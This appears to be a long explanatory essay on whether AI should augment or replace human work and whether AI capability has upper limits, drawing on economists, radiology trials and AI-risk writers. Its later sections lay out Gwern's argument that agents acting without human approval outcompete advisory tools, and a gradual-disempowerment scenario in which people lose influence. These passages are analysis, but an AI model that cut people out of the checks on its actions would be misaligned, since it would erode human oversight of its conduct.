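# Augmenting or Replacing Human Intelligence, and Whether AI Capability Has Upper Limits

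## The two questions and their terms

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether developers should build it to make people more capable or to do people's thinking for them. They also disagree about whether its capability has an upper limit. Capability here means how well a system performs across a stated range of tasks, given stated resources such as computing power and time.

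Both questions came up in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had invited researchers and industry leaders to see whether they could agree on principles for developing AI. Principle 19 in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the first under "Longer-term Issues", which the participants called capability caution, reads: "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ..."

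Before the meeting, the institute's staff compiled a long list of views from published reports, condensed it and surveyed the attendees. At Asilomar, small groups revised the drafts, in several cases producing competing versions, and a final survey of all the attendees measured support for each version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

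This sentence is modest, as any sentence that nine in ten participants can accept is likely to be. It takes no position on whether AI capability has a ceiling. Read literally, it counts equally against confident claims that AI will never match people and that AI can improve for ever. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), a commentary for the institute, read it more boldly, as advice to assume for now that there are no upper limits. That is a sensible rule for some kinds of planning, but it goes beyond the text.

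One of the signatories was Francesca Rossi, then a research scientist at IBM and a professor of computer science at the University of Padova. In *Francesca Rossi Interview*, Conn (2017) asked her which principles interested her. Her answer began with AI's purpose and led to the question of limits. She wanted AI systems that "augment human intelligence instead of replacing human intelligence". She argued that human and machine intelligence are complementary, so people working with AI will make better decisions and solve problems they cannot solve now. "I don't see any upper limit to that," she said.

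Rossi claimed only that the partnership has no limit, and she made no forecast of what AI might do alone. Her concerns also did not depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at almost all cognitive tasks. When Conn asked about aligning AI with human values, Rossi called it a problem for the systems that already worked with doctors and other professionals. Other signatories accepted the principle for other reasons, several of them out of caution.

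### Where the idea of augmentation came from

Rossi's preference is about as old as the field of AI. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), supplied an early version of it and the phrase "intelligence amplifier". *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) starts from the steam engine. A workman who controls a thousand horsepower contributes about a tenth of one horsepower from his own muscles, a ratio of ten thousand to one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

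Ashby thought such a device possible because he regarded problem-solving as selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and a small selection can set off a much larger one. His example was a man who knows two plumbers and chooses one to telephone, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits (2 to the power 15.6 is roughly 50,000). Similarly, a designer can build a machine that keeps searching until it meets the designer's conditions, and it may find solutions that the designer never could. Ashby's textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, ends with the thought that "intellectual power, like physical power, can be amplified". In his scheme, though, the person only states the goal and the machine does the solving, which in later usage is closer to replacement than to augmentation.

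In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed a closer partnership in which computers would do that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He distinguished this from systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, where the remaining staff did whatever the machine could not and were there, in his words, "more to help than to be helped".

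Licklider expected human-computer symbiosis to last for "a fairly long interim", but conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Based on that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

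Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set no such time limit. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He pictured an architect designing a hillside building at a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the view, works out distances and warns that one window will dazzle drivers on midsummer mornings. He saw the computer as one means of augmentation alongside language, working methods and training, and thought a change in one would lead to changes in the others. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, larger and more tiring, and asked what kind of science or government people would have built with no better tool.

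Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplification" because he did not plan to make people themselves more intelligent. He later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person and their tools. He expected this system to keep improving until every contributing discipline had stopped advancing, which is very close to what Rossi told Conn 55 years later. Commercial computing mostly developed differently. According to Macroresilience's 2013 essay *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision*, firms pay for the performance of the whole system, not for the skill of the person inside it.

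### Augmentation, replacement and complementarity

The first question uses three terms. Augmentation is using AI to make a person better at a task, or able to do a new one, while the person keeps doing it. For example, a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical scans, might read a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious spots. Replacement, or automation, is using AI to do a task that a person did, without that person, as when the software reads the mammogram and no radiologist looks at it. Complementarity is when a person and an AI together achieve more than either does alone.

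Augmentation and replacement describe who does the work, while complementarity is a result that only measurement can establish. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist working alone finds 80 of every 100 cancers, the software alone finds 88, and false alarms are equally common in every case. If the radiologist finds 92 with the software's help, the two are complementary. If the radiologist finds 85, the software has augmented the radiologist, but the hospital would find more cancers by using the software alone. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes if they compare only "doctor" with "doctor plus AI".

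*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a large Swedish trial that compared AI-supported screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group of about 53,000 women, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, as described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists. So the same product augmented one radiologist and, on the lower-scoring scans, replaced a second. The difference between augmentation and replacement often depends on how an employer arranges the work, a point that tends to be missing from arguments that treat them as two kinds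 of AI.

Earlier analyses of the trial found that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, with no rise in false positives, as reported in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The final analysis counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The researchers were testing whether AI support was no worse than double reading, and it met that standard. However, no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial does not show whether the remaining radiologist added anything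 to the software.

Adding AI does not guarantee a better team, either. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, explained in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check every mark and decide which are false. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, saw little reason for radiologists to keep repetitive tasks that AI does reliably, but warned that they can delegate a task safely only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. On that view, even replacement depends, for some time at least, on people who can do the job themselves.

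### Five sources of a ceiling

A ceiling, or upper limit, is a level of capability that a system cannot pass. The term means little unless the writer says what sets the limit, and there are at least five candidates.

- **Logic.** No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running, and no increase in computing power changes that.
- **Physics and resources.** Computation takes energy, matter and time, and no signal travels faster than light.
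- **The task itself.** If a tumour has left no trace in the image, no reader of any intelligence can find it there.
- **Present methods.** The techniques that developers use today might stop yielding improvements at some level, even though other techniques could go further.
- **Deliberate restriction.** A law or an agreement can forbid systems above a certain size or ability.

Some versions of "AI has limits" are therefore trivially true. Nobody in the debate thinks that AI will break the laws of logic or thermodynamics, or find information in a scan that isn't there. People disagree about where these limits lie in relation to human ability, and they can draw the wrong conclusion about that from a true law. Ashby imagined medieval engineers who knew that no machine gives out more work than goes into it, and wrongly concluded that no machine could amplify a man's strength. But a stoker shovelling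 coal can keep every wheel in a factory turning, because most of the energy comes from the coal. Whereas everyone accepts these limits, people disagree about whether present methods have one at all, and the evidence shifts with each generation of systems.

Restriction differs from the other four in that people choose it. *Keep The Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sketches a legal cap with example figures of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it. The institute also moved toward restriction. Its Asilomar list included a principle that superintelligence should only be developed for the benefit of all humanity, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and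 strong public support. Doubting that AI capability has a natural ceiling is consistent with wanting a legal one, and gives a person more reason to want it.

### Why the answers depend on each other

If AI levels off below human ability at some part of a job, people stay necessary for that part, whatever anyone prefers, and the useful question is how to divide the work. Licklider described operators in this position, who were left with the tasks that couldn't feasibly be automated. Such a job can be a poor one, but it is secure as long as AI remains below human ability at those tasks.

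If the upper limit of AI capability is somewhat above human ability, it is less clear whether AI would replace people or augment them. Software that reads scans better than a radiologist on average may still miss cancers that the radiologist would catch. The two together can then outperform the software alone, provided the radiologist can tell which of them is right when they disagree.

If the ceiling is very high, or if there is none in practice, the person's contribution may shrink until checking it takes more effort than it is worth. Augmentation would then be a phase, as Licklider expected. This is a problem for Rossi's position, because if the partnership has no upper limit, all of its later growth could come from the machine. But Engelbart's framework suggests that better tools lead people to better concepts, methods and training, so the human side grows too. Whether it could grow fast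 enough is an empirical question, and Engelbart did not have the evidence to settle it.

People might also stay involved for reasons other than ability. The law may require a doctor to answer for a diagnosis, patients may want one, or a society may decide to keep certain decisions in human hands. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues for a choice of this kind on a large scale. He contends that people can get almost everything they want without artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. He would have developers build "Tool AI" instead, systems that people control and that do not act as rivals or replacements. Under his plan, AI would continue to augment people because they had chosen to limit its capability.

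The debate has four positions, two about what AI is for and two about how capable it can become. So one person can hold a view of each kind, as Rossi did.

Supporters of augmentation want developers to build AI that makes human skill and judgement more valuable, with people still doing the work. Supporters of automation want AI to do the work itself wherever it can do it well, since they expect the largest gains to come from tasks that no longer depend on a person. Those who expect a plateau think resources will run out, or present methods will stop producing progress, before AI can do everything people can. Those who refuse to assume a ceiling argue that nobody has shown where one lies, and that governments and companies should prepare for systems well beyond human ability.

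## The case for AI that augments people

Most of the modern case for augmentation comes from economists, who build it on the task model. This model treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do. An electrician plans circuits, strips cable, installs it, finds faults and talks to customers, and a new machine rarely affects all of these tasks at once. How the machine affects the electrician's pay depends on whether it takes over a task, speeds one up or creates a new one.

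### What a machine does to wages and expertise

A small hypothetical economy shows the three effects. Average pay always equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share, the part of output paid to people for their work rather than to the owners of machines and other capital. Suppose production involves ten tasks, buyers spend equally on each, and people do six of them. Labour's share is then 60%, so if output per worker is $100 a day, average pay is $60 a day.

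Now a machine takes over one of the six tasks, and labour's share drops to 50%. Output rises because the machine is cheaper than the people it replaced, but it has to rise by more than 20% for average pay to exceed $60 again. If it rises by less than 20%, average pay ends up lower than before even though the economy produces more.

A machine that only speeds up a task leaves labour's share at 60%, so average pay rises with output. But the workers who use the machine can still earn less. If electricians install 20% more cable and the price of installation falls by 25%, their earnings fall by 10%. How far the price falls depends partly on how much more customers want to buy. In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that demand determines how AI affects workers in general, rather than how the AI is designed.

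When a technology creates a new task for people, they do seven of the eleven tasks, and labour's share rises to about 64%. Output also rises, because buyers can now get something that nobody sold before. Both changes raise average pay.

Each worker's portion of labour's share depends largely on expertise, the know-how that a specific task requires. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that expertise has market value only if it is scarce and some valuable activity requires it. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. This is because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the first job in one to three days, while the second takes years of classroom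 training and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

The effect of automation on workers therefore depends on which task a machine takes over. Word processors and AI both automate part of a screenwriter's work. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time on typing and editing, but they went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which could lower the price of storytelling, the work studios pay them for.

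Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. But across the whole American economy, labour's share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and today it is higher in rich countries than in poor ones that have automated less. If automation were the only influence, labour's share should have fallen steadily since the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to new tasks, and cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940.

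The new tasks did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, well before railways and clerical work raised wages. Since 1980, automation has mostly displaced American factory and office workers, while much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require far more education. So the historical record supports the claim that new tasks sustain wages overall, but it is much less reassuring for displaced workers.

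### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and his co-authors call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five categories, and only one meets this definition without qualification.

| Category | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Could rise or fall, depending on prices | Little change |
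| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster model of the electric stripper | Could rise or fall, depending on prices | Little change |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter, with which a technician can measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those who did the task before | Could rise or fall |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises | Rises |

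Labour-augmenting technology is only "ambiguous" in this scheme, despite its name. It helps workers do more of what they already do, but the extra output can lower the price of their work and cancel the gain. Expertise-levelling tools let less trained people do work that used to need a specialist, which helps them and customers but often hurts the specialist. New tasks avoid both problems because they don't make any existing group of workers less scarce.

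The difference is clearest in the paper's example of aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The economists imagine three AI tools. The first watches through a camera on a hard hat and tells an untrained person what to do next, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. The second advises a trained mechanic on tests and procedures, handles the paperwork and generates practice cases. It helps mechanics take on rarer and more complex faults, but also lets novices compete with their seniors. The third teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a job almost nobody does yet, so there are almost no incumbents to undercut. This third tool is unequivocally pro-worker, though the economists concede that it may also be a rare case.

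Not all of the paper's real examples clearly fit its definition of pro-worker AI. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, built an assistant that reads sensor data and drafts maintenance recommendations for its engineers to correct. It reportedly halved the time engineers spend on each report. Under the paper's classification, this is labour-augmenting, and the tool counts as pro-worker only if engineers use the saved time to work on harder problems they couldn't take on before. There are no data on the engineers' wages.

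The best-measured example is a voice chatbot for hearing-impaired couriers on a Chinese delivery platform. Couriers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, and those who could not hear well completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. After the platform added the chatbot, which converts between text and speech, the gap in reviews closed and the hearing-impaired couriers began to outperform the rest. The AI took over a minor task that had kept them from using skills they already had.

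An AI assistant in the Pacific Northwest guides custodial workers, some of them disabled, through cleaning jobs and checks the results by camera. Amazon manages its Flex delivery drivers through an app that can also dismiss them. The economists guess that the two systems are technically similar, but they consider only the custodial assistant potentially pro-worker. They say they cannot predict whether employers will end up using it the way Amazon uses its app.

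All of this assumes that AI won't be reliable enough to work unsupervised. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless because nobody is there to catch its mistakes, whereas a stethoscope improves a doctor's diagnoses without being perfect. They expect that AI will usually work better as a collaborator than as an autonomous worker, at least in teaching, nursing, craft work and other jobs that require judgement or dexterity. They also doubt that AGI is near. If AI did become reliable enough to do these jobs unsupervised, this part of the argument would be much weaker, and trials would be needed to find out whether the person still added anything.

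In a July 2026 essay, presented in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), Acemoglu forecast that AI would be able to completely take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. One of his reasons is that good technology can take a long time to become useful. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers gained little from it for two decades because of takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems. His forecast is thus partly about organisations, and it could prove right about employment even if AI improved much faster than he expects.

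### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, emphasizes power more. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that researchers have pursued human-like AI ever since, and that this goal leads society into a position it may be unable to leave.

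If a machine can substitute for a worker, the employer can turn down the worker's terms, but if it complements the worker by letting them do something new, the employer still needs them. Brynjolfsson traces this bargaining power to knowledge, since no one person knows enough to run a large business and an employer cannot own what an employee knows. Once that knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it. Income and decision-making then shift towards the owners, and concentrated wealth tends to bring political influence. People who have lost economic power can then be trapped, because they no longer have the political power to change their situation.

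A government could in principle tax the machines' owners and pay everyone else. Brynjolfsson accepts this, but points out that the recipients would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever controls the technology. He compares it with free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners became more powerful and did not do so.

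This argument doesn't depend on AI capability having an upper limit. The danger it describes grows as AI becomes more capable. But the proposed remedy also becomes less effective, because a system that outperforms people at a task can replace them even if no one designed it to imitate them.

Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation aims too low. He imagines that Daedalus, an inventor in Greek myth, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would no longer have needed to work, but they would still have had clay pots and bloodletting rather than modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that did not exist at the time. Similarly, Jeff Bezos could have cut costs a little by putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.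 Brynjolfsson thinks researchers still choose imitation partly because a human ability proves that the task is possible.

The Daedalus example is persuasive about machines that repeat existing work, but it assumes that the machines don't invent. If Daedalus had also automated his own job, the machines might have gone on to discover antibiotics. The claim that augmentation creates more value than automation therefore depends on people remaining necessary to invention, or at least speeding it up.

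He adds that whole occupations are hard to automate. Reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks that an American occupational database lists for radiologists. His 2018 study with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task, but it assessed the machine learning of its time. Even where the finding still holds, people can lose their jobs, because an employer may need far fewer of them if they do only the tasks that machines can't.

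### Why the market may build too little of it

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that companies are buying and building too few pro-worker tools, although they acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they are relying on anecdote. A shortfall would need explaining, because if these tools raise productivity, companies should want them without any encouragement. Acemoglu and colleagues consider whether the tools are less feasible or less profitable than automation, and whether investors expect AGI to make them obsolete, but they find market failure a more convincing explanation.

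Some of the failures lie with the companies that buy AI. Managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it. Even without a union, workers whose knowledge is essential to a profitable product often earn more than they could elsewhere, and economists call the difference a rent. Suppose a company pays a team $70 an hour, the team could produce $50 of value an hour in other jobs, and a machine can do the same work for $60. The company saves $10 an hour by buying the machine, but the workers lose $20. The economy is $10 poorer because it uses $60 of resources to free labour worth $50. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that firms do direct automation at tasks with high rents.

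Developers also have reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies already know how to make automation software and sell it to large businesses, and start-ups that build on their platforms, or hope to sell to them, have the same incentive. Pro-worker tools may also take years longer to develop. According to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, Acemoglu thinks they need field-specific data, more reliable systems and different architectures from those of general-purpose models. Workers may also resist these tools if they have to learn new skills to use them.

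Public policy adds to the imbalance. Brynjolfsson compares two businesses that each make a billion dollars in profit with AI, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second pays no payroll tax and has no employees to pay income tax. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Companies also tend to spend too little on training because the employees they train may leave for a competitor.

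Finally, the MIT economists blame an ideology that treats AGI as the highest goal of computer science. People inside the field have made a related complaint: in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the concept is so contested that it stops researchers from choosing useful goals, and that one of its traps is an illusion of consensus. By autumn 2026 Acemoglu was extending his criticism from jobs to the systems themselves. In a question reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he suggested that AI laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". By intelligence he means something general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings, and he does not think that pursuing goals autonomously is enough.

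The evidence for the incentive problems, such as tax rates, is stronger than the evidence for the influence of an ideology. Firms may instead pursue AGI because they expect it to be possible and very profitable. The incentive problems would justify some correction, and the MIT economists offer nine policy proposals, but the evidence for these problems does not show how much pro-worker AI an undistorted market would produce.

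### What collaborative AI would require

*Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) goes beyond criticising automation and offers a research agenda for what engineers could build instead. Gabriel Unger is an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. They do not oppose all automation, but they argue that too much AI research goes into it and that collaboration between people and AI poses technical problems which developers have largely ignored.

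One of these is to build "white-box" agents. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.) Developers usually judge an agent by its final output, and users may be unable to see or follow the steps that led to it. A white-box agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate products such as drafts, so that a person could step in partway through. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that coding agents produced finished programs with no source code for anyone to read. Programmers would have found such agents much more threatening because they could not have inspected or changed the work. Unger and Narayanan think many other professions are heading for that situation.

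The main obstacle to building AI that augments people is a lack of data on how they work. Programmers have left public records of their work in progress, including every revision, while lawyers, doctors and most scientists have not. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings and none of the sketches may produce a convincing new painting, but it cannot guide a painter through making one. Several companies are now collecting records of how people work. Unger and Narayanan note the paradox that these companies often want the records for automation, and that the same records could be used for either automation or augmentation. Better data will therefore not determine whether AI replaces people or augments them.

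They also want agents that respond quickly enough for real-time work. A user who has to wait twenty minutes after every question is at best delegating to the agent, not working with it. Speed matters less to a customer who wants only the finished product, which may be why it gets less attention than accuracy.

Both goals are compatible with AI continuing to improve, but they require that a person who can see the intermediate steps and respond in time has something useful to add. Unger and Narayanan call some of the most ambitious attempts to automate all labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds. If that judgement proved wrong, white-box agents would still help people check AI's work, but would no longer be clearly better at doing the work.

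### When institutions no longer need people

Brynjolfsson feared that the owners of AI would gain power over everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider problem, in which people as a whole lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing control.

People influence these institutions deliberately, through voting, strikes, boycotts and what they choose to buy. They also have influence because the institutions need them. Economies depend on human labour, and workers spend their wages on what they want, which guides what producers make. In the United States, labour receives around 60% of national output and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Governments depend on taxpayers, and so have a reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate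 this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

If AI replaces most human work, a government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and a strike by workers whom employers don't need has no effect. Each firm still has good reasons to replace people, since competitors that hand more decisions to AI will be faster and cheaper. Once people expect a skill to become obsolete, fewer will spend years learning it, which makes replacement more likely. In the milder outcome, people stay well off, perhaps through shares or public payments, but have little say over what the economy is for. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

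This is a reason to want people to remain necessary, and it means augmentation matters for more than wages. It gives less support to the idea that better tools would be enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to replace people to lose out to those who give in, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

This argument assumes more capable AI than any other argument for augmentation does. It depends on AI that can compete with people at almost all cognitive work, though AI could reach that level gradually. Acemoglu and his co-authors don't expect AI that capable soon. Readers who accept their view of AI's limits have less reason to worry about disempowerment, but if Kulveit's view is right, there is less reason to trust that pro-worker tools will last.

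In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out politics, because every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, as if societies would not organise against their own decline. Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The Hollywood strike is some evidence for Jedlička's view, because writers saw the threat early and acted on it. But they could pressure the studios only because the studios still needed writers, so the timing of resistance may matter as much as its strength.

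## The case for AI that does the work itself

People who want AI to take over human work argue that full automation would leave people better off, that nobody can prevent it, and that the distinction between replacing workers and augmenting them is confused. They often make these three claims without separating them, but each needs its own evidence. Someone can accept one and reject the others, as when an economist finds the distinction confused but still fears full automation.

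### Abundance without wages

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An AI system that made every nurse and engineer twice as productive would not meet this definition unless it could also do most of their work without them.

OpenAI's chief executive now describes the company's purpose in softer terms. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that AI should help everyone achieve their own goals and that as many people as possible should have it. Days later he posted that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Tadepalli, who quotes the post, thinks AI companies talk this way because it sounds better than admitting that they plan to automate almost all work. The post is compatible with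 the charter if it means elevating people as users of AI, not as employees. Someone whom no employer wanted to hire could still accomplish a great deal with a staff of AI agents.

Mechanize, an American start-up, announced in April 2025 that it would work towards "the full automation of the economy". It builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise completing long projects, coordinating with others and coping with interruptions. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put the potential market at the $18 trillion that American workers earn each year, or about $60 trillion worldwide.

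In a later essay, *Life after work*, the same three founders (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) expect full automation to make most people much richer. They accept that wages would collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but people also receive income from investments, property and government payments. The founders call a tenfold rise in national output a very conservative estimate, because companies could copy AI workers by the trillion, while a human workforce grows slowly. They also expect cheap cognitive work to speed up science, bringing cures for chronic diseases and perhaps a way to reverse ageing. This is the most persuasive part of their case, since a patient with an incurable illness gains more from an early cure than from medical researchers keeping their jobs.

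Barnett and his co-founders also present the end of work as a liberation, and compare it with the end of child labour. Farming families once needed children as young as five to help. Machines made those families richer, children went to school instead, and governments outlawed most of the work children used to do. Barnett and his co-founders think people may eventually see adult labour as they now see child labour.

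All of this depends on redistribution. The founders concede that people who own almost nothing and live on wages might lead dreary lives or even starve. They consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, where social spending has grown over a century from less than 10% of national output to between 15% and 35%. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying roughly 270 million adults that much would cost about $40 trillion a year, or around an eighth of the enlarged economy. The sum is plausible on those assumptions, but most federal revenue now comes from income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If wages collapsed, Congress would have to raise nearly all of the money from the owners of AI and other capital.

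The founders doubt that the rich could block this, because rich people have so far failed to abolish progressive taxes or large welfare programmes. But if Brynjolfsson is right about bargaining power, the century of rising social spending is weak evidence, because governments and employers needed people's labour throughout it.

Mechanize's comparison with Qatar has a similar weakness. Migrants make up about 94% of the country's workforce, but only citizens can claim most welfare benefits, which include minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. In the essay's analogy, humanity takes the citizens' place and AI does the migrants' work. Qatar shows that people can live well on the labour of others, but also that a claim on the proceeds comes from citizenship rather than from doing the work.

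Most people do not live in a rich democracy. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that if robots can make everything, poor countries can no longer industrialise as others did, by selling cheap factory labour to richer countries. Their governments also cannot tax foreign AI companies as easily as the United States can tax its own. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI listed the fair distribution of AI's benefits among the questions it hoped the world would discuss. In his 2026 principles, Altman adds that governments may need new economic models, but he does not propose one.

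Other critics object to different parts of the case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, thinks the founders' plan makes sense only if you hold beliefs he rejects, such as that AGI is fairly distant and that its problems will be easy to solve. Borretti, in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, reports that most mathematicians hate what AI is doing to their field because it takes away the thinking. Money can't directly replace the thinking, although a mathematician with an income and no job could still do mathematics for pleasure.

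### Why systems that act displace systems that advise

In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize's founders (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) also argue that society cannot choose between augmentation and automation, because technologies appear soon after they become possible, whatever anyone wants. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else does the same job. In the founders' view, full automation has no good substitute either, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while robots can clean a thousand rooms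 with nobody there.

The writer Gwern Branwen had made a more technical version of this argument in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay answered a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator who later worked on AI risk. Karnofsky distinguished two kinds of program. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries it out. Karnofsky thought that even very advanced AI could remain a tool, which would be much safer because a person would approve every step.

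Gwern's economic objection starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a job takes an hour, with 54 minutes of machine work and a six-minute human check, removing the check saves only a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about six and a half minutes, and the check takes up 92% of that. Removing it would then make the job twelve times faster. The better the AI, the more its user gains by leaving people out, even if the unsupervised system makes somewhat more mistakes.

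At some point the person may also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

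The other half of the essay argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Part of this is true almost by definition, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. The best possible agent is therefore at least as good as the best possible tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The more substantial argument is that acting helps a program learn. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If it receives labelled points at random, it needs on the order of 100 to locate the boundary to within 1% of the line's length. If it can choose each point, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about seven. Acting also produces data that would not otherwise exist. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program could not learn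 to grip by studying it, but a robot that tries a movement and adjusts the next one can learn. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which took it into positions that never occurred in the human games.

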